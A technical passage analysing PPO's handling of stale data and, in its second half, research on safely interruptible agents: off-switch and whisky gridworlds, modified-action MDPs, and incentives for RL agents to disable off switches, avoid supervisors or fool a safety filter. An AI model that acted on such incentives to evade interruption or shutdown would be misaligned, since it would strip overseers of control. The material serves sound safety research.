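Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried recomputing the advantages before each epoch, using the latest critic, instead of once per iteration. This worked better than the usual method, which shuffles transitions and keeps the advantages fixed, and better than two methods that kept stretches of each rollout together. They repeated the comparison with fewer other settings varying, to narrow the error margins, and concluded that stale advantages can hurt performance.

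Recomputing uses the improved critic, but it doesn't account for the change in the policy. Suppose a state is worth 8 under the old policy and the critic first estimates 5. If the estimate is otherwise correct, the advantage of the action that led there is about 3 too low. If the critic's estimate rises to 7 after an epoch, recomputing removes two thirds of the error. But the rewards and later actions in the rollout still come from the old policy, so recomputing gives a better estimate of the old policy's advantage. The gain from recomputing is therefore evidence that errors in the critic matter, but we can learn little from it about the harm from an outdated policy.

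The study also compared GAE with V-trace, which, unlike GAE, reweights for a change in policy, and found no significant difference. This was to be expected because the advantages were computed at the start of each iteration, when every ratio is 1 and V-trace has nothing to correct.

### Training on data from a buffer

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, observed that the old policy does two jobs in PPO's objective. It serves as the denominator of the probability ratio, which corrects for how the data were collected, so for this job it has to be the behaviour policy. It is also the reference point that clipping keeps the new policy close to. For the second job any recent policy will do, and they call this one the proximal policy, π_prox. Their decoupled objective keeps the two apart:

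average over the batch of (π_prox / π_behaviour) · min( rₜ Âₜ , clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ), where rₜ = π_new / π_prox

In ordinary PPO, the behaviour policy and the proximal policy are the same, so the formula reduces to the usual clipped surrogate. The two policies differ when the data are several iterations old. Suppose the policy that collected the data gave an action a probability of 0.20, the policy at the start of the current iteration gives it 0.30, and a few gradient steps have since raised this to 0.33.

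| Version of the objective | Weight that corrects for old data | Ratio used for clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy for both jobs | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Recent policy for both jobs | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Decoupled | 1.65 | 1.10 |

If the action was good, the first version discards the sample because 1.65 is above the limit of 1.2, even though the policy has hardly changed during this iteration. The second version keeps the sample but gives it too little weight. The decoupled version keeps it with the correct weight.

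Hilton and colleagues tested all three on the Procgen games by holding each batch in a buffer for a fixed number of iterations before PPO trained on it. The delay imitates large training systems in which data collection and learning run at the same time. They ran each setting four times.

Using the recent policy for both jobs made training highly unstable after even a short delay. Using the behaviour policy for both also reduced performance after a short delay, because clipping restricted policy updates unnecessarily, although the extra restriction helped when the data were very old. The decoupled objective lost very little performance until the delay reached about eight iterations, or more than 500,000 environment steps.

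The decoupled objective still omits the ratios for earlier actions, so it doesn't correct for the change in visited states, and its advantages come from old rollouts. These two shortcomings did little harm on Procgen, even at delays much longer than any in ordinary PPO, but the ratio for the action itself was essential.

PPO took 24 gradient steps per iteration on Procgen, so a delay of eight iterations amounts to 192 steps. That is fewer than the 320 steps the policy takes within a single iteration in the 2017 MuJoCo setting. The steps aren't directly comparable, though, because the minibatches were much larger on Procgen (8,192 transitions, compared with 64).

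Hilton and colleagues also tested fresher data, using a version of PPG with one policy epoch. They reduced the number of parallel games from 256 to 1, which cut the data per iteration from 65,536 steps to 256. They adjusted the learning rate and other settings to compensate, and kept the proximal policy's age the same in environment steps. The final normalized scores at the two extremes differed by 0.052 on average, and by 0.019 without one outlier game. Using much fresher data therefore made little difference once the speed of learning was the same.

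They concluded that PPO needs to limit how fast the policy changes, and that the policy's distance from the behaviour policy matters much less, contrary to the usual justification.

*GIPO* (2026) gives a similar example from a simulated robot door-opening task with stale data. More of the old samples had almost no influence on the update under PPO's clipping than under methods that reduce their weight smoothly. The PPO policy's KL divergence stayed low, but it received less reward than several of the alternatives. We would expect this when clipping measures distance from an outdated behaviour policy.

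### Mixing several recent batches

Another way to reuse data is to mix the latest batch with older ones, as GePPO does. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such methods also change the clipping rule or re-evaluate the old data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reuse. The paper's two variants keep each transition's original advantage and leave the rest of PPO unchanged.

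The first variant divides the new policy's probability by that of the policy that collected the sample. The second divides it by the average probability over all the policies in the mixture, a method known as the balance heuristic. Suppose the latest policy chooses an action with probability 0.5 and an older one chose it with probability 0.01. If the older policy collected the sample, the first variant gives a ratio of 50. If the mixture contains only these two policies, the average is 0.255 and the second variant gives a ratio of 1.96. At the start of an update, the ratio under the balance heuristic cannot exceed the number of policies in the mixture.

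Montenegro and colleagues proved a lower bound on the improvement for both variants. Each bound contains a penalty that the current update can't reduce, because the penalty depends on the differences between the earlier policies. For the balance heuristic, adding more iterations to the mixture never reduces this penalty, so the policies in it should be close to one another. A different replay-based algorithm, from *Policy as Data* (2026), has the same trade-off, since a short window of past data gives noisy estimates and a long one biases them toward older policies.

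### Outliers in the gradient

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, studied noise instead of bias. They compared the first gradient step of each iteration, which they call on-policy, with the remaining off-policy steps. They ran PPO 30 times on each of eight MuJoCo tasks, with 320 steps per iteration.

They mostly used PPO without ratio clipping, value clipping or gradient clipping. At selected steps, they froze the networks, computed a separate gradient for each of the 64 samples in a minibatch and measured the kurtosis of the gradients' lengths. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so it is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. They report its fourth root, which is about 1.31 for a normal distribution. With 64 samples, the root can't exceed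 about 2.8, which it reaches when 63 gradients have the same length and one differs.

On the first step, every ratio is 1, so each sample's gradient is ∇log π · Â. Outliers in these gradients became more extreme as training went on. The ∇log π factor stayed free of outliers, so they came from the advantages, mainly large negative ones. A2C had the same trend, but it was weaker.

To study the off-policy steps, Garg and colleagues recorded all 320 steps of an iteration at three points in training: at the start, at half the agent's best reward, and at its best reward. The outliers in the policy's gradient grew substantially from step to step within an iteration, while those in the critic's gradient grew much less. The growth was strongest early in training. It disappeared when they divided each policy gradient by its probability ratio. PPO keeps the advantages fixed during an iteration, so the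 growth had to come from the ratios.

They explain this with an example in which the policy is a bell curve. Suppose the old and new policies have the same centre but different standard deviations, σ_old and σ_new. If the new curve is narrower, the ratio can't exceed σ_old/σ_new. If it is wider, the ratio has no upper limit, because the new policy gives far more probability to actions that the old one almost never took. The chance that the ratio exceeds a large value x then falls roughly like x^(−α), where

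α = σ_new² / (σ_new² − σ_old²)

This is a heavy-tailed distribution, and only its moments below α are finite. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the kurtosis is infinite if α is 4 or less. For a policy with a single action dimension, this gives:

| Increase in standard deviation | KL divergence | α | Variance of the ratio | Kurtosis of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.009 | 5.8 | Finite | Finite |
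| 20% | 0.030 | 3.3 | Finite | Infinite |
| 50% | 0.128 | 1.8 | Infinite | Infinite |

Increasing a one-dimensional Gaussian policy's standard deviation by 20% is enough to make the kurtosis of the probability ratios infinite, even though the KL divergence is only 0.03. This example covers only policies that become wider, but PPO's policies often become narrower during training. A shift in the mean can also produce large ratios, but with less extreme tails.

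To test the effect on learning, Garg and colleagues trained the version without clipping for 20 and 30 epochs per iteration instead of 10. Outliers in the ratios became more extreme, while those in the advantages didn't change. Training became unstable, and the best reward the agents reached fell as the number of epochs rose. Garg and colleagues attribute the lower rewards to the outliers and not to the policy moving too far, because the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed limited up to 30 epochs. Beyond 30 epochs, the policies often diverged.

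The extra epochs also gave the policy more opportunity to overfit the batch and trained the critic for longer, so this experiment can't establish the cause. In a second experiment, which provides better evidence, Garg and colleagues replaced the ordinary average of the gradients with one less sensitive to outliers. Their method splits each minibatch into blocks, averages the gradients within each block, and takes the geometric median of these averages (the point with the smallest total distance to them). If five blocks gave gradients of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 40 for a single parameter, the ordinary average would be 9.2 and the median 2.

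With this change and no clipping of any kind, the simplified PPO came close to full PPO on seven of the eight tasks. The median doesn't correct for old states or advantages, which suggests that noise was the larger problem. But it also prevents a few samples from causing a large step, so part of its benefit may come from limiting how much the policy changes.

When Garg and colleagues applied PPO's clipping to the same data, it also reduced the outliers. But clipping can't remove outliers with a negative advantage and a high ratio. For example, a sample with a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −4 still has a weight of −20. When they limited the size of negative advantages directly, with a threshold tuned for each task, performance improved on five of the eight tasks.

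### Damage to the network

The problems described so far would mostly end with each iteration, because PPO then collects a new batch and resets the ratios. Moalla and colleagues studied harm that carries over into later iterations. They trained PPO with 4, 6 or 8 epochs on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 on MuJoCo, with five runs per setting and the same learning rate throughout.

The experiments measured the policy network's feature rank and its ability to learn something new. Feature rank is the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. A low rank means the network represents different states in nearly the same way. The test of learning ability was how well a saved copy of the network could learn to imitate a random network within a fixed training budget.

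The rank eventually declined in five of the six Atari games, and more epochs made it decline sooner. In Phoenix, the policy's rank and its ability to fit new targets deteriorated until performance collapsed. The critic still had a high rank at that point, so it didn't cause the collapse. The policy didn't recover with fresh data because the network could no longer improve its objective much on any batch.

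A small example from the paper shows how clipping can fail when the rank is low. Suppose the last layer has only one working feature, with a value of 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and the policy initially chooses between two actions with equal probability in both states. The first action has a positive advantage in both, and the clip range is 0.9 to 1.1. Samples from y stop contributing once the ratio in y passes 1.1. Samples from x keep changing the shared parameters until the ratio in x also reaches 1.1, and by then the ratio in y has risen to 1.29.

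More epochs sped up the collapse, but PPO also collapsed on Phoenix with the standard four epochs when Moalla and colleagues doubled the length of training. Doubling the length of training adds as many gradient steps as doubling the epochs to eight, so the damage may depend on the total number of updates rather than on reuse itself.

Moalla and colleagues then added a penalty on how much the last hidden layer's values, measured before the activation function, changed during an iteration. The rank rose, the ratios exceeded the clip range by less, and the collapses on Phoenix and NameThisGame, another Atari game, disappeared. This supports the idea that damage to the network contributes to the failure. But the penalty also limits changes in the policy, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the damage from the effect of the policy changes that accompany it. Resetting the optimizer's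 running averages before each batch helped somewhat but didn't reliably prevent collapse.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation, which applies to policies with bell-shaped action distributions. As such a policy becomes more certain, its standard deviation σ shrinks. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the typical gradient then grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the objective at least in proportion to 1/σ². A learning rate that was safe early in training can therefore become too large later. They also argue that some known remedies for lost learning ability work because they affect σ.

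This can't explain the Atari collapses, because those policies have no σ and ended up close to random instead of too certain. For robot control, it suggests that PPO can become unstable late in training even when the number of epochs stays the same.

### Old data or repeated data

With the two sets of Procgen experiments, we can separate the effects of the data's age from those of training repeatedly on the same batch. Cobbe et al. and Hilton et al. used the same games and nearly identical PPO settings. Both used eight gradient steps per epoch, so we can calculate how many steps old the data were when PPO last used them.

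| Version of PPO | Epochs on each batch | Age of the data at the last step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 23 steps | Best number of epochs |
| More epochs | 6 | 47 steps | Worse than 3 epochs |
| Decoupled, with a delay of eight iterations | 3 | 215 steps | Little loss |

Data more than 200 steps old did little harm if the policy hadn't trained on them before, while data less than 50 steps old were worse when the policy had already trained on them several times. The age of the data therefore can't be the main reason why six epochs did worse than three. Siboni's scheduling experiments suggest the same, since correcting for the change in visited states added mostly noise at ordinary settings. GePPO's success with older batches is also consistent with this conclusion.

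This leaves at least three explanations for the harm from extra epochs on Procgen. The policy may overfit the batch, it may change too fast because it takes twice as many steps per iteration, or the additional critic training may interfere with the policy in a shared network. In PPG, which trains the critic separately, extra policy epochs still brought little benefit, so interference can't be the only explanation.

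Overfitting is a plausible limit on the number of epochs, but these experiments don't test it directly. If it were the main limit everywhere, larger batches should allow more epochs. Yet PPO did best with three epochs on Procgen, with batches of 65,536 transitions, while ten is standard on MuJoCo, with batches of 2,048. The tasks and networks differ too much for this comparison to show whether overfitting is the main limit.

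Noisy ratios probably matter more on MuJoCo than on Procgen because the minibatches are smaller. If one sample has a ratio of 20 and all the others have a ratio of 1, that sample has 24% of the total weight in a minibatch of 64, but only 0.2% in a minibatch of 8,192. This may be why Hilton and colleagues could use old data safely while Garg and colleagues saw training become unstable.

For a new task, Hilton and colleagues recommend starting with one epoch and monitoring the share of ratios outside the clip range. With several epochs, they consider a share well above 20% a sign that the learning rate is too high. In some of Wang and colleagues' MuJoCo runs, over 30% of ratios left the range, so the steps were probably too large by that standard.

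## Theory and small-scale tests of learning under intervention

In an ordinary PPO run, the action the policy samples is also the action that takes effect. Under an intervention, the two can differ. A supervisor may stop a robot, a safety filter may replace a dangerous command, or a damaged motor may produce a different movement from the one commanded. The sampled action is then called the intended action, and the one that takes effect is called the executed action.

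A learner can respond badly to this in two ways. If its value estimates include the reward lost to interruptions, it can learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling its off switch. If its estimates leave out changes to its own behaviour, it can learn to damage itself, because it values every state as though it will still act well afterwards.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the first problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it back in, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes is the more important job, but the interruptions reduce its average reward to 0.5, so a robot that learns from its total reward will stay inside. Route A in the two-route example had the same structure.

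Deleting the interrupted trips from the data isn't a safe remedy because it can introduce its own bias. For example, if people mostly step in when a trip is going badly, the remaining trips make performance look better than it is.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. Their scheme has three parts. I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, π_INT is the policy that takes over (it might stop all movement), and θ is the probability that the takeover succeeds. The executed actions follow

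π_executed(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

If I(s) = 1 and θ = 0.9, the action comes from the interruption policy 90% of the time and from the agent's own policy the other 10%.

A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 under which the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task. The definition compares the agent's policy with the best one from the situations that the interrupted agent reaches, assuming no further interruptions. So the agent must learn to act as if it will never be interrupted again, even if people end up interrupting it every time they want to.

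θ has to stay below 1 during training because an agent that never acts freely in a state can't find out what its actions do there. Orseau and Armstrong proved that θ can nevertheless rise quite quickly. In one of their schedules, both the exploration rate and the chance that an interruption fails are 1/√n at the nth visit to a state. By the 10,000th visit, each is 1%, so the agent gets to try a random action about once in 10,000 visits. These chances shrink like 1/n, and the sum of 1/n is infinite, so the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

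They then proved three results for tasks with finitely many states:

- Q-learning is safely interruptible, because the best next action in its update doesn't depend on what a supervisor allowed.
- Sarsa isn't, because the next action in its update is the executed one, so its estimates include the interruptions.
- A variant called Safe Sarsa is. It draws the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, even if the interruption policy chose what really happened.

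The counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action b pays 0.9 and the agent stays there, while action a pays 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, a also pays 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which pays 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a has a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the value of always choosing a is at most 1.75, even if we count only the first possible interruption. Always choosing b in the first state has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so Sarsa learns to choose b and never enters the second state. However long it trains, it loses 0.2 compared with the best uninterrupted policy.

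Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. One of their examples was REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method and a forerunner of PPO.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments for both problems. The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 points for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

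In the off-switch environment, the agent must pass through a corridor with an interruption cell to reach the goal. Half the time, an agent that enters this cell is stuck there until the episode ends and finishes with about −100 points. It can avoid this by first stepping on a button, off the direct path, that disables the interruptions. Pressing the button earns the most reward, but Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions and so takes the direct path. They therefore used a separate safety score, hidden from the agent, that counts only the reward from uninterrupted episodes. The detour to the button lowers this score by about 4 points.

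In the whisky-and-gold environment, the agent's goal is to reach a gold coin, and a flask of whisky stands on the way. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent should walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, two algorithms that use neural networks. A2C is the on-policy method that PPO reduces to when it takes a single step per batch, and Rainbow is an extended form of deep Q-learning. They ran each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable.

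A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, which agrees with Orseau and Armstrong's theory. But Rainbow's result depended on how the code recorded interrupted actions. When an interruption replaced the intended action, "left", with "up", Rainbow had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", its data would have shown that moving left from the interruption cell often fails. The interruption would then have looked like a property of the corridor, and Q-learning would have had a reason to avoid being interrupted.

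The whisky test didn't make sense for A2C, which has no separate exploration rate for the whisky to change. Leike and colleagues instead compared Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, with a version that used Sarsa's update. The Sarsa version learned to avoid the whisky, while the Q-learning version drank it and earned less.

They explained both results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, which also separates Sarsa from Q-learning near the cliff. An off-policy algorithm values the whisky as if the agent will still go straight to the gold after drinking it, so the whisky appears to add 5 points with no downside. An on-policy algorithm also accounts for the agent's random moves after drinking. On this account, an on-policy method should avoid both the interruptions and the whisky, and an off-policy method should avoid neither.

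### Decision processes with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021) rejected this explanation in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They showed that two versions of Sarsa, both of which they class as on-policy, respond to interventions in opposite ways.

Their framework extends the standard picture of states, actions and rewards, whose formal name is a Markov decision process (MDP). A modified-action MDP adds a function

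P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this is just π(a | s). With an action constraint, P_A sets the forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a constraint forbids the third, the executed probabilities are 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, not only on what it does in the current state, so the framework covers a supervisor who inspects the policy network before letting the agent act. It also covers worn motors, exploration noise and errors from compressing a network to fit on a small chip.

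Reinforcement learning algorithms optimize different objectives, which all lead to the same best policy in an ordinary MDP. Langlois and Everitt worked out what happens to each objective when P_A changes the actions.

**Reward maximization** searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, without using information about the task's structure. Its solution is the best policy given the interventions.

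**Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning. It asks for action values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · average over s′ of max Q(s′, ·)

and a policy that always picks the action with the highest value. P_A doesn't appear anywhere in this equation, so the solution is the same as in the MDP without interventions.

**Policy value** is the objective behind Sarsa. It replaces the maximum with the value of the next action a′:

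Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · average over s′ and a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Extending Sarsa to interventions is ambiguous, because the next action a′ could be either the intended or the executed action. Langlois and Everitt call the first version "virtual" and the second "empirical". Virtual Sarsa works the same way as Safe Sarsa.

### Intended or executed later actions

The two-route example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose route A leads to a gate, where the agent can continue and earn 10 or stop and earn nothing. The policy continues 90% of the time and stops 10% of the time, as exploration. Half the time, a supervisor overrides it and makes it stop. Route B still pays 8. Without discounting, the algorithms value the routes as follows:

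| Algorithm | Value of the gate | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best action | 10 | 8 | A |
| Virtual Sarsa | 0.9 × 10 | 9 | 8 | A |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 | 4.5 | 8 | B |

All three can learn from the same recorded trips. Like ordinary Sarsa, Virtual Sarsa uses the current policy's own choices and takes no maximum, yet it ends up with the same route as Q-learning. As exploration fades out, its value for route A also rises to 10, while Empirical Sarsa's rises only to 5.

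Empirical Sarsa takes interventions into account only from the next step on. It gives "continue" a value of 10 when the agent is already at the gate, because Q(s, a) is the value of an action once it has taken effect. The supervisor blocks half of all attempts, but this doesn't lower the value. So the agent avoids the gate beforehand, but at the gate it doesn't try to get round the supervisor.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives to avoid intervention. An adversarial state incentive is a reason to steer toward states with fewer interventions, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive is a reason to change the current action, or the policy itself, to avoid the intervention. They mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

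| Objective | Reason to avoid states with interventions | Reason to get round an intervention on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | No | No |
| Policy value, intended actions | No | No |
| Policy value, executed actions | Yes | No |

The dispute over the on-policy explanation is partly about words. The policy and the supervisor together produce the data in an interrupted run, so one could say that virtual Sarsa is off-policy in the usual sense, since it learns about one policy from another policy's data. On that reading, the explanation of Leike and colleagues still works for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa. But it doesn't distinguish empirical Sarsa from reward maximization, which have different incentives even though both learn from what the agent actually did. We also can't use the label "on-policy" to predict anything about interventions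 until we know whether "policy" refers to the intended or the executed actions.

### What the proofs require

Langlois and Everitt also proved that the algorithms reach these solutions when they store a separate value for every state and action. Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the task without interventions if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa does too, provided its exploration fades out.

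The condition on exploration is harder to meet than in an ordinary MDP, because it applies to executed actions. If a supervisor always blocks an action in some state, the agent never sees the action's result, however often the policy chooses it while exploring. Orseau and Armstrong avoided this problem by letting some interruptions fail, which may be unacceptable when the blocked action is dangerous.

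Empirical Sarsa's two equations may also have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the first action is worth 2 and the second −2. The third gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the policy is certain to choose the third action, the intervention replaces it with the second. When the policy always chooses the first action, the third is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the policy should switch to it. Once it has switched completely, the third action's value drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the policy should switch back. Mixing the two doesn't help, because the third action is then always worth more than the first.

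If a solution exists, empirical Sarsa converges to it under the same conditions as virtual Sarsa. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, an Alignment Forum summary that shares the paper's title and that Langlois helped correct, notes that the paper doesn't characterize when this circular dependence is stable.

### Four algorithms on the two tasks

Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa on the tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They also tested an evolution strategy to represent reward maximization. It makes random changes to a policy and favours those that raise the total reward.

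They simplified the tasks somewhat. In the off-switch task, an interruption now moved the agent to a separate cell, where it stayed, so that interruptions depended only on the current state. They also shrank the whisky grid to four cells by two. Random moves do less harm on such a small grid, so after the agent drank, a random action that usually led away from the gold replaced its choice 90% of the time.

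The results record whether the trained policy moved toward the button or the whisky at its first chance to do so:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The split matches the theory, with the two Sarsa variants on opposite sides. The off-switch result for virtual Sarsa is the least certain. Individual runs switched back and forth between strategies, and the average probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate, which they used for this task because learning was too slow with the decreasing rate from their proofs.

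On a third task, with simulated oversight, empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy also learned different behaviour, as expected from their different objectives.

None of the four algorithms handled both the off-switch and the whisky task correctly. An algorithm that ignores interventions also ignores the effects of the whisky, and one that accounts for them has an incentive to disable the switch. But the designer can treat the two cases differently by choosing which action to record. If Q-learning records the intended action after the whisky, the data will show that attempts to move toward the gold usually fail. Q-learning then treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This reverses the change that Leike and colleagues made to Rainbow. Choosing which action to record works only when the intervention depends solely on what the policy does in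 the current state. If a supervisor also considers the policy's behaviour in other states, changing the recorded actions cannot make the intervention part of the environment.

### The odd result for REINFORCE

Langlois and Everitt did not test PPO. The closest algorithm they tested was REINFORCE, which they included in one further experiment. The agent chooses once among three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The intervention executes each action with a probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), so the most likely actions under the policy become the least likely to be executed.

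| Algorithm | Policy's probabilities for the actions paying 1, 0 and −1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and both Sarsas | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 |

Q-learning and the Sarsa variants identify the best action and choose it every time, so the intervention almost always picks one of the other two. The evolution strategy uses only the total reward, so it learns to favour the worst action, which gets the best one executed more often. REINFORCE learns neither behaviour and earns the least reward.

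REINFORCE matters here because, like PPO, it adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. Langlois and Everitt say that it can be shown to behave differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, but they left a precise description to future work. Its gradient is meant to increase expected return, so one might have expected it to maximize reward as the evolution strategy does. Their intervention is very unusual, so the experiment gives little idea of what REINFORCE would do with an ordinary off switch.

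### Several learners, and a different reward

A safely interruptible algorithm may not be enough when there are several agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car sometimes brakes by hand, but doesn't dare to when the other car is close behind. The rear car loses time whenever the front car brakes, so it learns to follow too closely. The rear car is never interrupted itself, and it treats the braking as part of the traffic.

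El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed the condition that an update, given the state, the actions of all agents and the current values, must not depend on how often interruptions occur. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa meet this condition, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't. The condition is sufficient for safe learning if every agent learns values for the combined actions of all agents. It isn't sufficient if each agent sees only its own actions, even in very simple games. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such agents can still learn safely if they receive a signal when an interruption happens and remove the affected data. In this setting, the remaining data have the same transition probabilities as an uninterrupted run, although Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing data can cause bias.

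A newer approach changes the reward but not the learning algorithm. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with PPO and A2C to collect coins on small grids. The agent shuts down after a set number of steps, but each grid has a button that delays the shutdown. The aim is an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down and still collects as many coins as it can in the time it has.

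Each agent plays 32 rounds on grids that look identical, and its reward for coins falls if it keeps choosing the same episode length. With two possible lengths, an agent in its fifth round gets 0.9 times the normal reward if it chose the current length in three of the four earlier rounds, and 1.11 times if it chose it in only one. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can't alternate on purpose and does best by choosing at random.

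The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results on grids the agents hadn't seen in training. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths, and with two lengths it runs from 0 to 1. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
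| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The new reward made PPO's choice of episode length far more random, and the agent also collected a larger share of the coins. But this experiment doesn't test the distinction between intended and executed actions, because nothing overrides the agent's actions. The shutdown time is part of the environment, so even Q-learning would take it into account.

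### From tables to neural networks

The proofs of Orseau and Armstrong and of Langlois and Everitt for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table of values and unlimited experience. But the part about which later actions a learning target counts doesn't depend on the table, because it follows from the formula for the target. If the formula uses the best next action or the intended one, the target still doesn't use the executed action when a network replaces the table.

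The guarantee of convergence does not extend to neural networks, however. In a table, interventions change how often the algorithm updates each entry, which does not affect the final values if every entry gets enough data. In a network, states share parameters, so interventions also change which states dominate the training. Suppose a supervisor always turns a robot back at the top of a staircase. A table would keep its initial value for going down the stairs, but a network would extrapolate a value from other places, and that value could be too high or too low. The robot might then learn to seek out or avoid the staircase for reasons unrelated to its objective.

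Leike and colleagues' Rainbow agent is some evidence that the theory can hold for a small network on a small grid. It also shows how easily a standard feature can upset the prediction. Rainbow normally uses returns over several steps, and they had to switch this off. With three steps, the target is

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³ max Q(sₜ₊₃, ·)

The second and third rewards depend on actions that the agent executed, and the maximum is taken only after that. Most of those actions are random after the whisky, so the target includes part of the damage. Leike and colleagues found that with this setting Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, although most people would still call Rainbow off-policy. PPO's advantage estimates cover many more than three executed steps.

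## What PPO's update implies about interventions in its rollouts

Langlois and Everitt's proofs don't cover PPO, but its formulas are simple enough to derive how it should respond to interventions. The predictions in this section come from such derivations, not from experiments. PPO should treat interventions at later steps as consequences of its earlier actions, as empirical Sarsa does. How it treats an intervention at the step where it happens depends on what the code records.

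### How later interventions reach the advantage

The rewards in GAE's one-step errors come from executed actions. In the gate example from the previous section, the supervisor's overrides reduce the average reward of trips along route A to 4.5, while route B gives a reward of 8.

With λ = 1, the advantage of choosing A includes those rewards directly. With λ = 0, it includes only the critic's estimate for the gate. But the critic trains on the same trips, so its estimate also settles at 4.5. PPO therefore takes the overrides into account for any choice of λ, unlike Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which ignore them. If the policy currently picks A with probability 0.7, the advantages are −1.05 for A and +2.45 for B, and PPO learns to take B.

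### Four ways to record an overridden step

The override also affects the decision at the gate itself, and its effect there depends on which action is recorded. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between training on the intended action and the executed one. They expect the intended action to suit on-policy methods better, because the executed action may not have come from the current policy. A programmer can also store the executed action with its true probability, or leave the step out of the loss.

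To compare these options, suppose the gate has a detour that gives a reward of 7 and is never blocked by the supervisor. Continuing gives a reward of 10, but the supervisor blocks half of all attempts, and a blocked agent stops and gets nothing. The average reward for trying to continue is therefore 5.

If the rollout records the **intended action**, PPO stores "continue" even when the agent was stopped. The override then acts as part of the environment, like a door that jams half the time. PPO compares 5 for continuing with 7 for the detour and learns to take the detour. Empirical Sarsa would compare 10 with 7 and keep trying to continue. With this record, PPO has both incentives that Langlois and Everitt describe: it learns to avoid places where interventions happen, and to get round an intervention on the spot.

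*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) proves the corresponding result for safety filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The policy gradient stays unbiased if it uses the log-probability of the action the policy sampled and the advantage of the filtered behaviour.

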